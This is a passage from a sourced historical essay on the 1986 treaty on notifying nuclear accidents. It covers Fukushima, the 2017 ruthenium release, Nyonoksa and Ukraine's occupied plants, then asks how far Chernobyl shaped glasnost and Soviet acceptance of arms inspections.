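Japan probably chose Article 3 because it did not expect dangerous doses in any other country. But it had ordered people near the plant to leave, so the EU's test would have made notification compulsory. Japan similarly asked for help without ever invoking the Assistance Convention, according to the IAEA. On 15 March it asked the agency for experts on radiation monitoring and health, and the next day the agency forwarded Japan's request for robots and remote-controlled aircraft to the United States and France.

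### The ruthenium cloud, 2017

At the end of September 2017, air filters across Europe began detecting ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal produced in nuclear fuel. At least 14 countries detected it, according to *Detection of traces of ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France*, a notice from ASN, the French nuclear safety authority. A reactor accident would have released many other radioactive substances, and their near-absence suggested a plant that reprocessed spent fuel or made radioactive sources. Weather models placed the origin in the southern Urals, where Russia has its Mayak complex, the site of the 1957 waste tank explosion near Kyshtym.

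Rosatom, the state corporation that owns Mayak, denied that there had been an accident at any of its sites. But the Russian weather service reported "extremely high pollution" at two stations in the southern Urals, one of which measured 986 times the previous month's level, according to Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group. The Moscow Times (2017) reported that the environment ministry then accused the weather service of an "incompetent evaluation", and that the consumer protection agency said the highest levels were at least 200 times below the permitted limit. A 986-fold rise can still be far below the limit because the air normally contains almost no ruthenium-106. In December a senior Mayak official nearly conceded that his plant could have been the source, according to Bellona (2017), while Rosatom continued to deny it.

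The IAEA asked 43 member states in the region whether they knew of an event that could explain the cloud, and none did. It also collected measurements from 36 countries. Russia supplied readings from six places and Kazakhstan from none, according to Safecast, a volunteer radiation-monitoring group.

A Russian nuclear safety institute then set up an international commission, which met twice in 2018. BGE, Germany's nuclear waste company, reported that the members agreed that about 100 terabecquerels of ruthenium had escaped and that it posed no health hazard wherever it had been detected. According to IRSN (2018), a statement from France's radiation protection institute, the commission ruled out a medical source and a falling satellite, and considered it plausible that the ruthenium came from an accident with spent fuel about two years old. The commission could not agree on where the release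 had happened. A Russian inspector said he had seen nothing unusual at Mayak. ENSREG, the group of European nuclear regulators, regretted the lack of a joint conclusion and kept to its own view of where the cloud came from.

Scientists kept investigating the release of radioactive ruthenium without any admission of an accident. Masson and colleagues combined about 1,100 air readings with 200 measurements of fallout on the ground in *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (2019). According to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*, the air readings came from 176 stations in 29 countries, many of them in networks that governments had set up or strengthened after Chernobyl. Masson and colleagues concluded that an undeclared accident had happened at a reprocessing plant in the southern Urals, possibly Mayak. Other estimates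 of the release are as high as 250 terabecquerels.

Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, used five air filters from Vienna to answer the open question of whether the fuel had come from a weapons programme. They measured the stable forms of ruthenium, which do not decay. Four filters from before and after the episode held the natural mixture, but the mixture on the filter from the week of the cloud differed by tens of per cent.

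The ruthenium on the Vienna filter matched fuel that had spent its full life in a Russian type of civilian power reactor. Plutonium builds up in fuel the longer it stays in a reactor, and splitting plutonium produces more of the heavier forms of ruthenium than splitting uranium does. Fuel for making weapons comes out early, before much plutonium has built up. Mayak routinely reprocesses the type of civilian fuel that matched, and Hopp and colleagues think the accident most likely happened there, perhaps while workers were making a strong radioactive source for a physics experiment in Italy. That job required fuel that had cooled for about two years instead of the usual three.

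The evidence that Mayak was the source is strong but circumstantial, and it is less clear whether Russia broke the treaty. The 1986 convention's duty to report covers only releases that could be significant for safety in another state. ASN wrote that the convention required the country responsible to come forward, although it found no danger in France. It reported that food might have exceeded European limits within a few tens of kilometres of the source, while Mayak is well over 100 kilometres from Kazakhstan, the nearest foreign country. Russia could therefore have admitted an accident and still argued that it had no duty to report it. If Mayak was the source, Russia's worse offence was giving the IAEA a false answer, which the treaty does not clearly prohibit for a state that has never reported an accident.

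### Nyonoksa, 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian weapons test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five Rosatom employees and reportedly two military personnel. The Defence Ministry said radiation had remained normal, but the state weather agency said it had risen by up to 16 times in the nearby city of Severodvinsk, according to The Fiji Times. The agency later identified short-lived isotopes of strontium, barium and lanthanum, which suggested that a small reactor was involved.

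Russia described the accident as a failed test of a rocket engine. According to the Atlantic Council's *With nuclear stakes, the world cannot afford Russian obfuscation*, the US State Department concluded in October that the explosion had happened while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, which had lain on the seabed for more than a year after a failed test.

According to the University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)*, the CTBTO confirmed that one seismic station and three stations that detect very low-frequency sound recorded the event. But the closest radiation detectors were in Russia and run by Russian agencies. Finnegan's *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast* (ABC News, 2019) reported that two stopped sending data on 10 August and two more on 13 August. Russian officials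 mentioned network problems, an explanation that Arms Control Wonk's *the Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019) treated with suspicion. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said sending the data was voluntary. He had a legal point, because the test-ban treaty has never entered into force.

The Arms Control Association's *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* noted that the accident also raised questions about Russia's openness under the Notification Convention. The treaty covers military reactors, which could include one in a missile. But no dangerous release is known to have reached another country, so Russia probably had no duty to notify anyone. Shcherbina's 1986 promise would not have required notification either, because it also covered only accidents that threatened other countries. Russia could have reported the accident voluntarily under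 Article 3, but doing so would have drawn attention to a secret weapon.

### Why the compulsory clause goes unused

None of these four accidents led to a formal notice under Article 2. Fukushima was by far the largest nuclear accident since Chernobyl, so if it did not lead to one, smaller accidents probably did not either. One reason is that few accidents since 1986, if any, have sent dangerous amounts of radiation across a border. Governments also have good reason to avoid Article 2, because a government that invokes it concedes that it may have endangered its neighbours, who might then ask for compensation. It can send the same information under Article 3 without conceding anything.

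### Ukraine's plants in wartime

The treaty's drafters had in mind a government that controls its own power stations. In February 2022 Russian forces seized the Chernobyl site and held it for about five weeks, and in March they took the Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe. Ukraine's regulator kept reporting to the IAEA but soon had trouble reaching the staff at both sites. That June Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told national emergency officials that the system was "being tested like never before", according to FluTrackers (2022), which reposted the IAEA's account. *Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, a yearbook article, records that countries belonging to a separate treaty on the safety of power stations also referred to the two 1986 conventions, and that some began revising their plans for an accident across the border.

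If the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant had a serious accident, it is not obvious who would have to report it. The duty falls on the state with jurisdiction or control, and Ukraine has the legal claim to the plant while Russian soldiers occupy it. Both countries are parties to the treaty, and each would probably blame the other.

The IAEA has responded by stationing its own staff at the plants, at Zaporizhzhia since September 2022 and at Chernobyl since January 2023. Neither of the 1986 treaties gives it a right to do this, so it needs the consent of whoever controls the site. Its team was at Chernobyl on 14 February 2025, when a drone hit the steel shelter over Unit 4 and started a fire. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The IAEA's staff heard the explosion and reported within hours that radiation levels were normal, so other governments did not have to rely on either side's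 account. In December 2025 the agency reported that the shelter could no longer properly confine radioactive material. The strike did not trigger the Notification Convention because no significant release had occurred.

The same problem has since arisen elsewhere. The Counter-IED Report's *From Preparedness to Resilience* says that after the 12-day conflict in June 2025, which damaged Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA could say that radiation in the Gulf was normal because countries in the region were sending readings to its 48-nation monitoring system. On 17 May 2026, a drone damaged electrical equipment at the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant had to use diesel generators, Grossi told the agency's board (IAEA 2026).

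The 1986 treaties turned 40 in September 2026, but they do not provide for regular reviews. Parties to the power station safety treaty, by contrast, must submit reports at least every three years for other members to examine. National emergency authorities meet in Vienna to discuss how the 1986 treaties are working, and the IAEA has held at least 12 of these meetings. The meetings can improve procedures but cannot change what the law requires. Under Article 14 of the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a majority of the parties would have to ask for a conference, which could amend the treaty by a two-thirds vote. Each state would still be free to reject the change.

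### Does the treaty matter without detectors?

A sceptic can argue that the treaty has made little difference. Japan would surely have reported Fukushima without it, and Russia announced the Tomsk-7 explosion although it probably didn't have to. In 2017 Russia chose to stay silent, and the treaty did not prevent this. Air filters caught the ruthenium, weather models showed roughly where it came from, and a university laboratory identified the fuel. On this view, governments that want warnings should spend on monitoring stations.

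The treaty's defenders can reply that it sets up routines for getting information. In 1986 Swedish diplomats had to ask Moscow for information and received curt denials. In 2011 the IAEA already had a contact in Japan's regulator and reached it within the hour. In 2017 the emergency centre formally asked Europe's monitoring networks for their readings so that it could recommend protective measures if necessary, according to *Evaluation of Hungarian monitoring results and source localization of the 106Ru release*. The agency could have made such arrangements without a treaty, but governments are more likely to staff a telephone all night if the law requires it.

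They also say that the treaty provides a standard for blaming a government that hides an accident. ASN could point out that no country had come forward "as required by the 1986 convention", a criticism nobody could have made of Moscow in April 1986, before the convention existed. This benefit looks weaker, since the embarrassment did not lead Russia to admit an accident and European regulators ended up expressing regret.

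Detectors inside the country where an accident happens can stop transmitting, as they did after Nyonoksa, and those outside can measure only what has already escaped. At Fukushima, other governments needed to know whether more radioactive material would escape. That depended on water levels and pressures inside the reactors, which only the operator could supply. The ruthenium studies appeared two and three years after the cloud, too late to guide an evacuation.

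## Did Chernobyl push Gorbachev toward glasnost?

Gorbachev was already promoting glasnost when the Chernobyl reactor exploded, but the accident probably sped the policy up, most clearly by making the government quicker to admit later disasters. The accident's best-documented effect came between 1987 and 1990, when anger at the state's concealment helped to build movements in Ukraine, Belarus and Lithuania that the Communist Party could not control.

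People who say that Chernobyl caused glasnost may mean any of three things:

- It began glasnost. If so, Gorbachev should have had no real policy of openness before 26 April 1986.
- It sped glasnost up. If so, officials and editors should have started releasing things they would previously have kept back, and the accident should explain the change better than Gorbachev's existing plans do.
- It destroyed public trust, so that openness escaped the party's control. If so, people should have lost confidence in the state because of the accident, organised around it and demanded more than the leadership meant to allow.

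### Glasnost before the accident

Gorbachev called for glasnost in a speech to party ideologists in December 1984, three months before he became leader. In July 1985 he put Alexander Yakovlev, who favoured a freer press, in charge of the party's propaganda department. By the party congress of February 1986, glasnost was official policy.

Newspapers had begun to test glasnost before the accident. In January 1986, *Sovetskaya Rossiya* printed a letter from a reader who asked why Soviet television covered earthquakes and volcanoes in Latin America so well but kept quiet about similar disasters at home (The Spectator, 1986). The reader thought this showed an unjustified distrust of the audience. In March, a Ukrainian literary weekly published an article by Lyubov Kovalevska, a journalist in Pripyat, about poor materials, a shortage of skilled workers and unrealistic deadlines at Chernobyl's Unit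 5, then under construction.

Goble's *Explosive end to denial* (2001) overstates the accident's effect by claiming that it forced the leadership into glasnost and that Gorbachev only later gave the new openness that name.

Still, the policy had hardly touched accidents. In the spring of 1986, a Soviet editor could criticize a lazy factory manager but could not expect to print news of a fatal explosion. In *The Chernobyl' Accident* (1987), a secret research paper, CIA analysts wrote that glasnost was only "in its infancy" at the time. They compared the first Soviet response to Chernobyl with the response in 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Both times Moscow imposed a news blackout, grudgingly admitted the event under foreign pressure, and then counterattacked with propaganda.

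Gorbachev also had reasons for reform unrelated to the accident. At the February congress, party leaders faced slow economic growth, a long war in Afghanistan and a costly arms race, according to a Moscow Times (2019) review of Plokhy's book on Chernobyl. The price of oil, which earned much of the country's foreign currency, had fallen by more than half over the winter. Gorbachev wanted the press to expose officials who obstructed his economic plans, and he would have wanted this even without the accident.

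But according to the review, the leaders still believed the system was basically sound and only needed a boost from science and technology, including more nuclear power. If Chernobyl changed Gorbachev's mind, it should have changed that belief.

### What Gorbachev said afterwards

The most quoted evidence is Gorbachev's own essay for the accident's twentieth anniversary, *Turning Point at Chernobyl* (Gorbachev, 2006). He wrote that the accident, more than his reform programme, was perhaps the main cause of the Soviet collapse. He also wrote that it had made much greater freedom of expression possible, and that he had come to divide time into the years before and after it.

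In the essay, Gorbachev wrote that glasnost was "already established" by April 1986 and that the accident showed how important it was to continue the policy. The essay is often cited as proof that Chernobyl produced glasnost, but in it he says at most that Chernobyl sped the policy up.

Gorbachev also had a reputation to protect. In December 1991, ten days after Ukrainians voted for independence, their parliament accepted a report that charged the Soviet leadership, including him, with criminal conspiracy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Burned Into Earth, Etched in Memory*. The report claimed that the government's denials had caused thousands of avoidable deaths. The accusation was politically convenient for a new state, and the number is doubtful, but the charge gave Gorbachev a motive to present the accident as the moment he learned the value of openness. His 18 days of public silence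 would then look like part of the lesson.

Parts of Gorbachev's defence are weak. He denied any concealment and pointed out that members of Shcherbina's commission ate local food and went without respirators on their first night, which they would not have done if they had understood the danger. That is reasonable evidence that they did not understand it that night, but it does not explain why the leaders kept hospital counts secret in May. He also wrote that the leaders had no information for a day and a half, which would mean they had it by early afternoon on 27 April, about 30 hours before the TASS notice. He dated *Pravda*'s first report to 28 April, although TASS did not release its notice until that evening.

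Gorbachev gave different accounts at other times. In a passage listed in QuoteWise's *Mikhail Gorbachev*, apparently from his memoirs, he said Chernobyl had exposed "the failure of the old system" but had badly damaged his reforms by knocking the country off its tracks. In the Gorbachev Foundation's *Perestroika and New Thinking*, he traced the reforms to a conviction that free people would show more initiative. These accounts are compatible, but anyone arguing that Chernobyl was decisive has to choose among them.

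A story flattering to Gorbachev was circulating within months of the accident. The CIA analysts had heard that he wanted to publish the news promptly and that everyone in the Politburo except Chebrikov of the KGB and Vorotnikov resisted. Dobrynin, the former ambassador to Washington, had given West European communists a similar impression. The analysts suspected that Gorbachev's supporters might have planted the story. They had also heard the opposite rumour, that Shcherbytsky, the Ukrainian party leader, had contacted Gorbachev within an hour of the explosion and that Gorbachev had told him to say nothing.

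Neither story fits the evidence well. At the Politburo meeting of 28 April, Ligachev, Yakovlev and Dobrynin also favoured a quick announcement, so Gorbachev was not a lone reformer that day. If he first heard of the accident at about 5 a.m., as Plokhy writes, he could not have given orders about it by 2:30 a.m.

Some of his colleagues also remembered Chernobyl as a shock. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, wrote in his memoirs that it had torn the blindfold from their eyes. According to Ukrinform, Gorbachev's interpreter, Pavel Palazhchenko, recalled that Moscow was "on the verge of panic" and that few people trusted the official version. But they too were writing after they knew how the reforms had ended, so documents from 1986 are better evidence.

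### Gubarev's letter

Vladimir Gubarev, *Pravda*'s science editor, wrote his secret letter to the Central Committee after visiting the Chernobyl area from 4 to 9 May. The National Security Archive has published the whole letter in English. Much of it describes practical failures. Helicopter pilots, bus drivers and soldiers unloading lead had no protective clothing. Civil defence units had no working radiation meters. The builders had roofed the turbine hall with the same flammable material used on a textile factory in Bukhara that burned down in the early 1970s.

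Gubarev also thought people in Kyiv were panicking mainly because nobody had told them the city's radiation levels. At first, no Ukrainian leader went on television or radio to explain the situation, and Prime Minister Oleksandr Lyashko, the first to appear, did so only after meeting foreign journalists. Television mostly showed dance troupes and other entertainment. Residents learned that officials were sending their own families away, and a thousand people queued at the party's ticket office.

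He also described an exception to the silence. Hryhoriy Revenko, the party secretary for the Kyiv region, visited Chernobyl often and kept local party members informed, and Gubarev saw less panic there than in the city. One journalist's impression of two very different places proves little, but Gubarev's argument challenged the usual case for secrecy. On 28 April Gromyko had worried that frank wording would cause panic, whereas Gubarev, a trusted party journalist, told the leadership that silence had caused it.

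Gubarev wanted a leader to tell people in Kyiv that there were "no grounds to worry" and no danger to their children. This was a risky promise in early May, when radiation in the city was elevated. He saw information chiefly as a way to keep people calm and was not asking for a free press. He went further in public that September, when a Moscow literary journal printed *Sarcophagus*, his play about dying radiation patients and negligent officials.

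It is hard to tell whether the letter itself changed anything, but its argument soon appeared in print. The CIA analysts noticed several *Pravda* articles that blamed incomplete information for harmful rumours. Fyodor Burlatsky, a prominent pro-glasnost commentator, wrote that the media's early silence had damaged the government's credibility. Reformers had argued before Chernobyl that secrecy was wasteful, and now they could point to a city of 2.5 million people where it had visibly failed.

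### Did the press change?

Taylor (2013), in *Glasnost v. Glasnost'*, divides historians into those who think Chernobyl exposed glasnost as hollow and those who think it was a turning point. The second group disagrees about whether the accident forced the leaders to be more open or gave Gorbachev the chance to do what he already intended. They usually date the change to between 10 May, when the first newspaper correspondents supposedly reached the site, and Gorbachev's speech on 14 May. The 10 May date is too late, since Gubarev had arrived on 4 May.

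Taylor argues that Gorbachev, like Lenin, meant glasnost as a tool of the party, with the press exposing only the faults that the leadership wanted exposed. In 1987 Gorbachev told editors that glasnost did not permit them to publish just anything. Taylor therefore thinks the coverage of Chernobyl did what Gorbachev intended, and was neither a failure nor a turning point.

His main evidence is *Soviet Life*, a magazine that the Soviet government published for American readers. In February 1986 it had run seven pages on Pripyat, in which the plant's chief engineer promised that automatic systems would shut the reactor down "even if the incredible should happen". After the accident the magazine followed Gorbachev's television speech closely, praising Soviet heroism, attacking the Western media and moving quickly on to nuclear disarmament. Its September issue included a timeline of eleven events.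 The first nine were about disarmament, and the tenth was Chernobyl, listed under the date of Gorbachev's speech instead of the explosion. The magazine also claimed that no civilians had radiation sickness and that robots did almost all the work in highly radioactive areas.

A magazine for Americans is a poor guide to what Soviet citizens could read, though Taylor cites studies that found similar habits in *Pravda* and *Izvestia*. His definition is a bigger problem, because almost any coverage the leaders tolerated would count as a success. He is right about what Gorbachev wanted from the press in 1986, but Gorbachev could have used openness as a tool and still allowed more of it after Chernobyl than before. The government's handling of the next disasters is a better test of whether he did.

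The passenger liner *Admiral Nakhimov* collided with a cargo ship and sank in the Black Sea on the night of 31 August, killing more than 400 people. Within two days officials gave journalists figures for the dead and missing. According to the CIA analysts, the government also dismissed the responsible minister and publicised the prosecution of those it blamed. Soviet media reported a train collision that killed 40 people and two coal mine explosions in Ukraine just as promptly.

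On 3 October an explosion and fire disabled K-219, a submarine carrying nuclear missiles, in the Atlantic east of Bermuda. TASS reported the fire the next day, and the submarine sank on 6 October.

The *Nakhimov* is stronger evidence than K-219. The liner sank close to a Soviet port, where no foreign government could have forced the news out, although hundreds of survivors would have talked. K-219 was on the surface in full view of American aircraft, a week before Gorbachev was due to meet Reagan in Iceland. Its case shows only that Moscow had learned not to wait for foreigners to announce a Soviet nuclear accident.

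The other landmarks of early glasnost fit less well.

| Date | Event | How likely is it that Chernobyl contributed? |
|---|---|---|
| 13–15 May 1986 | The film-makers' union votes out its old leaders | Unlikely; the congress was already in preparation |
| Summer 1986 | Reformist editors take over *Ogonyok*, *Moscow News* and *Novy Mir* | Possible; Yakovlev had been running propaganda for a year |
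| 31 August 1986 | *Admiral Nakhimov* sinks, and officials soon release casualty figures | Probable |
| 3–6 October 1986 | K-219 burns and sinks, and TASS reports the fire within a day | Probable, though silence was hardly practical |
| 16 December 1986 | Gorbachev telephones Sakharov and ends his exile in Gorky | Little sign of it |
| 27–28 January 1987 | Gorbachev asks the Central Committee for contested elections | Indirect at most |

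Sakharov's release has more direct explanations than Chernobyl. Western governments and scientists had pressed for it for years, and eight days before Gorbachev telephoned Sakharov, another well-known dissident, Anatoly Marchenko, had died after a hunger strike in prison. At the January 1987 plenum (a full meeting of the Central Committee), Gorbachev was mainly concerned that the party apparatus was blocking his economic reforms.

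The appointment of new editors mattered most to readers, but its link to Chernobyl is harder to judge. Under them, *Ogonyok* and *Moscow News* became two of the boldest publications in the country. Chernobyl may have sped up the appointments, but the timing fits equally well with the propaganda chief needing a year to replace the previous editors.

### Did the accident change Gorbachev's mind?

*Gorbachev and the Chernobyl Disaster*, by the historian Vladislav Zubok, gives a reason to think that Chernobyl did push Gorbachev toward glasnost. According to Zubok, Gorbachev concluded from the crisis that the entire old system was sick and that the country needed another revolution. In June and July 1986 he attacked the nuclear establishment for "servility, bootlicking, cliquishness" and for persecuting people who thought differently. In September he said that Russians needed a new Chernobyl every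 day to wake them up.

At the February congress, Gorbachev and his colleagues still thought the system was basically sound. The best evidence that the accident affected him personally concerns this belief, the one that ought to have changed if Chernobyl mattered. That evidence dates from the summer of 1986, long before he had a legacy to defend.

Zubok thinks Gorbachev made a scapegoat of one of the few Soviet industries that could compete with the rest of the world, and reacted to later crises in the same way. The second point weakens the case that Chernobyl pushed him toward glasnost, because a leader who treated every crisis as proof that the system was rotten might have reached the same conclusion after some other failure. But Zubok is too kind to the nuclear industry, whose reactor Shcherbina had just called potentially dangerous.

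He also points to the cost. The government spent 3 billion roubles on the disaster in the first month, and by early 1989 Ryzhkov put the total at about 8 billion. Ryzhkov called this a devastating blow to an economy that was just recovering. So Chernobyl may have helped openness while making economic reform harder.

Plokhy makes a stronger but careful claim for the accident's influence. In Gulf News' *Serhii Plokhy*, he said that there might well have been glasnost without Chernobyl, but that glasnost "happened when it happened and how it happened" because of it. He argues that radiation threatened party members, policemen and KGB officers as much as everyone else, so secrecy became a legitimate complaint for the whole of society. This explains the form glasnost took better than its timing, because Gorbachev had started the policy before the accident and the public campaigns Plokhy has in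 mind mostly came later.

Chernobyl probably brought forward the honest reporting of disasters, perhaps by a year or more, and strengthened Gorbachev's position against officials who wanted to keep the press quiet. There is much less evidence that it led to the return of dissidents or the first steps towards elections.

### What stayed secret

The government became quick to announce new accidents, but it went on hiding the consequences of Chernobyl. Soviet citizens could not read the long report that Legasov had presented in Vienna. According to the CIA analysts, two technical journals with small readerships printed a 20-page summary in November 1986. By April 1987, glasnost had gone far enough for *Moscow News* to print a complaint by two journalists that information on Chernobyl was becoming harder to get, and that the authorities were giving the IAEA facts that they withheld from the public.

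Food was an especially sensitive subject. In August 1986 the Politburo's Chernobyl group had about 10,000 tonnes of contaminated meat in cold storage and expected another 30,000 tonnes by the end of the year. Its secret minutes, which Yaroshinskaya quotes in her essay for Savranskaya's collection, recommend spreading the meat as widely as possible around the country and mixing it into sausages and tinned food, one part to ten parts of normal meat. The Stasi had reasoned the same way about its exports, and here too shoppers could not know what they were buying. About five years after the accident, a deputy prosecutor general told Yaroshinskaya that between 1986 and 1989 contaminated districts had produced 47,500 tonnes of meat and 2 million tonnes of milk that exceeded the permitted radiation limits.

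The trial of the plant's managers in July 1987 was a chance for the Soviet authorities to show that they had become more open. The day before it opened, CIA analysts wrote in *USSR* (1987) that Western journalists would reportedly attend, and that the trial could backfire on Moscow by reviving criticism of its handling of the accident. Foreign reporters saw the opening, but the court heard most of the case behind closed doors. It sentenced Bryukhanov, his chief engineer, the deputy chief engineer and three less senior men to between two and ten years in labour camps. The CIA's longer study concluded that the authorities had probably closed the trial to keep testimony about the reactor's design from the public.

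Sonja Schmid begins *Producing Power* (2015), her history of the Soviet nuclear industry, with this trial. According to Savranskaya, she examines the rival explanations of the accident: operator error, the reactor's design and the failings of the Soviet system as a whole. Her work is a useful check on the story of Chernobyl and glasnost, because how much reform the accident seemed to call for depended on who was blamed. The court blamed six employees, Gorbachev blamed a self-satisfied establishment, and many Ukrainians came to blame Moscow.

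The liquidators, who had cleaned up the site, also found that glasnost had limits. In October 1986 a group of them wrote to *Pravda* from a sanatorium near Kharkiv. They had radiation sickness and lacked winter clothes, specialist doctors and the housing they had been promised. *Pravda*'s editor sent the letter to the Politburo. As Savranskaya recounts, the Central Committee then passed a resolution, signed by Gorbachev, that condemned their treatment as "unacceptably heartless". Getting such complaints to the party's leaders was one of Gorbachev's aims for glasnost, but the exchange gave no new information to other liquidators or the public.

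In November 1988, Sakharov wrote to Gorbachev about Chernobyl secrecy, protesting against the obstruction of *The Chernobyl Notebook*, an account of the disaster by the nuclear engineer Grigori Medvedev. Sakharov warned that he would make the work known abroad. *Novy Mir* published it in 1989.

Soviet newspapers did not print maps of the contaminated areas until 1989, although the state weather service had mapped radiation levels across Ukraine, Belarus and Russia by July 1987. Savranskaya has since published the 1987 map. The newspaper maps showed about 155,000 square kilometres of contaminated land, according to the University of Alberta's *Chernobyl's legacy led to fall of Soviet Union, improved safety* (2020). For three years, families well outside the evacuated zone had grown food and raised children without knowing that their land was contaminated.

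*Manual for Survival* (2019), by the MIT historian Kate Brown, focuses on this later concealment. Drawing on Soviet health archives, Brown argues that the state, and then international agencies, played down illnesses that local doctors were recording. Many radiation scientists think she attributes too much of this illness to fallout. Residents and outside scientists could not properly examine the question while the records were secret.

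Chernobyl was harder to move on from than a sunken ship, which a government can announce and punish somebody for. The fallout meant years of compensation, resettlement and medical care, as well as doubts about every other nuclear plant. CIA analysts thought Moscow wanted the subject to fade because it was unwilling to keep paying. The Los Angeles Times quotes David Marples, a historian who was already studying the Soviet nuclear industry in 1986, as writing that Chernobyl may have been both the pioneer of glasnost and "its first casualty".

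### How openness escaped the party's control

The leaders' initial silence damaged public confidence. More than a year after the accident, the CIA analysts found that Soviet citizens were still criticising it, and that some thought it had shown glasnost to be insincere. Official assurances about cancer had not stopped the rumours. The KGB had made matters worse in Kyiv in May 1986 by confiscating radiation meters from research institutes, apparently to keep people calm. It returned them about two weeks later.

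Distrust soon turned into organised opposition, especially to nuclear power:

- In Ukraine, about 60 members of the Academy of Sciences signed a petition in April 1987 against finishing Units 5 and 6 at Chernobyl. A national weekly was reportedly about to publish it when Moscow shelved the two reactors.
- In Belarus, protests helped to stop a nuclear plant near Minsk. Legasov confirmed in November 1987 that public opposition was the reason.
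- In Lithuania, people demonstrated in 1986 and 1987 against the Ignalina plant.
- In Armenia, some 2,000 people marched in Yerevan in October 1987 to demand the closure of a nuclear plant and a chemical factory.

The analysts nevertheless expected public opinion to have little effect on Soviet nuclear policy, an odd judgement given that their paper listed several abandoned projects. They were more perceptive about politics, warning that Chernobyl might become "a focal point around which disgruntled citizens can organize".

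Ecology was a relatively safe subject for a first protest, because people could demand clean soil and safe reactors without calling for the end of Soviet rule. Plokhy told Dovzhyk in *Nuclear Roulette* (2026) that the first mass demonstration in Kyiv, in the autumn of 1988, was about Chernobyl. Green World, an environmental group led by the writer Yuri Shcherbak, became one of Ukraine's first independent political forces. Rukh, which later led the campaign for independence, grew out of the same protests and put Chernobyl in its programme. Plokhy found that a plurality of candidates in the parliamentary elections of early 1990, and perhaps a majority, mentioned the disaster.

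Lithuania followed a similar course. In September 1988 thousands of people formed a ring around the Ignalina plant, with support from Sąjūdis, the new national movement. In the interview *Chernobyl: The History of a Nuclear Disaster*, Plokhy said that mass movements in both republics first formed around anti-nuclear protest and only then took up independence. By contrast, he said, no mass movement ever formed against the war in Afghanistan.

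In Belarus, which received some of the heaviest fallout, the publication of the maps in 1989 brought large crowds onto the streets. An annual protest march, the Chernobyl Way, began that year. The University of Alberta article quotes Marples as saying that Chernobyl "more or less killed off the Soviet system" by setting off the movements that followed.

That overstates Chernobyl's role, because these movements had other grievances. Lithuanians wanted to undo the Soviet annexation of 1940. In Belarus, the discovery of mass graves from Stalin's time at Kurapaty, outside Minsk, did at least as much as Chernobyl to unite the opposition. Ukrainians were also campaigning for their language, and in 1989 miners in the east of the republic went on strike over pay and living conditions. Mirnyi (2023) makes the more defensible claim that Chernobyl and ecology were among the leading issues in Ukraine's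 struggle for independence.

Later events also suggest that nuclear power was only part of the complaint. Independent Lithuania kept Ignalina running until 2009, and Ukraine still gets more than half its electricity from Soviet-designed reactors. Many protesters seem to have objected above all to Moscow's power to build such plants on their land and lie about the risks.

This makes the claim about lost trust the best supported of the three, provided it allows for the other grievances and the delay. The claim also depends on glasnost already being under way. The 1957 explosion at Kyshtym contaminated a large area and forced thousands of people from their homes, but no movement followed, because the state kept the accident secret and would have arrested anyone who organised a protest. By 1988 Gorbachev had made protest possible, and in 1989 Soviet newspapers printed the maps, which showed millions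 of people what their government had kept from them.

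## Did Chernobyl help make Moscow accept foreign arms inspectors?

Chernobyl probably helped only a little. It made Gorbachev and some of his colleagues more afraid of nuclear war, and it probably helped keep Soviet nuclear tests suspended in the summer of 1986. But Gorbachev had publicly offered on-site inspection in January 1986, three months before the accident. He also had other reasons to want arms agreements, and the West would not sign them without inspection.

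A leader can come to fear nuclear war more and still refuse to let foreign inspectors onto his bases.

### What Moscow had refused and what it accepted

In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that American and Soviet aircraft photograph each other's territory. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, dismissed the idea as spying, and for most of the next thirty years Soviet diplomats made much the same objection to inspectors on the ground. Because American society was far more open, Moscow stood to give away more secrets through such visits than it would learn from inspecting the United States.

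Moscow had occasionally been willing to allow limited inspections. In 1962 Khrushchev offered two or three a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, but Washington wanted more. In 1985 the Soviet Union also let IAEA inspectors into a few of its civilian nuclear plants under a voluntary agreement, though it still kept foreigners away from its armed forces.

The change came at the Stockholm conference, where 35 states from Europe and North America had been negotiating since January 1984 on ways to make a surprise attack less likely. Under the accords of September 1986, governments had to announce large military exercises in advance, and other states could come and check. Lars-Erik Lundin's policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute quotes the key article, which gives each state "the right to conduct inspections on the territory of any other participating State" within a zone from the Atlantic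 to the Urals. A government did not have to accept more than three inspections a year, but it could not refuse them altogether.

In December 1987 Gorbachev and Reagan signed the INF treaty to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles. It let each side's inspectors into the other's missile bases. A private group of American scientists had already set up instruments near a Soviet nuclear test site.

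| Arrangement | Foreigners admitted | What they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Semipalatinsk seismic stations, July 1986 | American scientists, working with Soviet colleagues | Whether anyone had set off an underground nuclear explosion |
| Stockholm accords, September 1986 | Military inspectors from the other participating states | Troops and exercises in the European part of the country |
| INF treaty, December 1987 | American government inspectors | Missile bases, the destruction of missiles and the exits of a missile factory |

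The Stockholm accords covered troops and tanks, not nuclear weapons, so a new fear of radiation does not obviously explain why the Soviet government would let Western officers observe its forces.

### The offer of January 1986

On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev announced a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by the year 2000. In its first stage, the two superpowers would halve their long-range weapons over five to eight years. Compliance would be checked by on-site inspection as well as by satellite, and Gorbachev said Moscow was ready to discuss further methods.

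According to Zubok's *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, and Georgy Kornienko, a deputy foreign minister, drew up the plan without the government's other arms control specialists and persuaded Gorbachev to adopt it. The National Security Archive reports that Andrei Grachev, who later became Gorbachev's spokesman, thought Gorbachev had "trapped" his own military into supporting very deep cuts by accepting the plan. The military may have been trapped into accepting inspection in the same way, since the General Staff could hardly object in principle to something its own chief had proposed.

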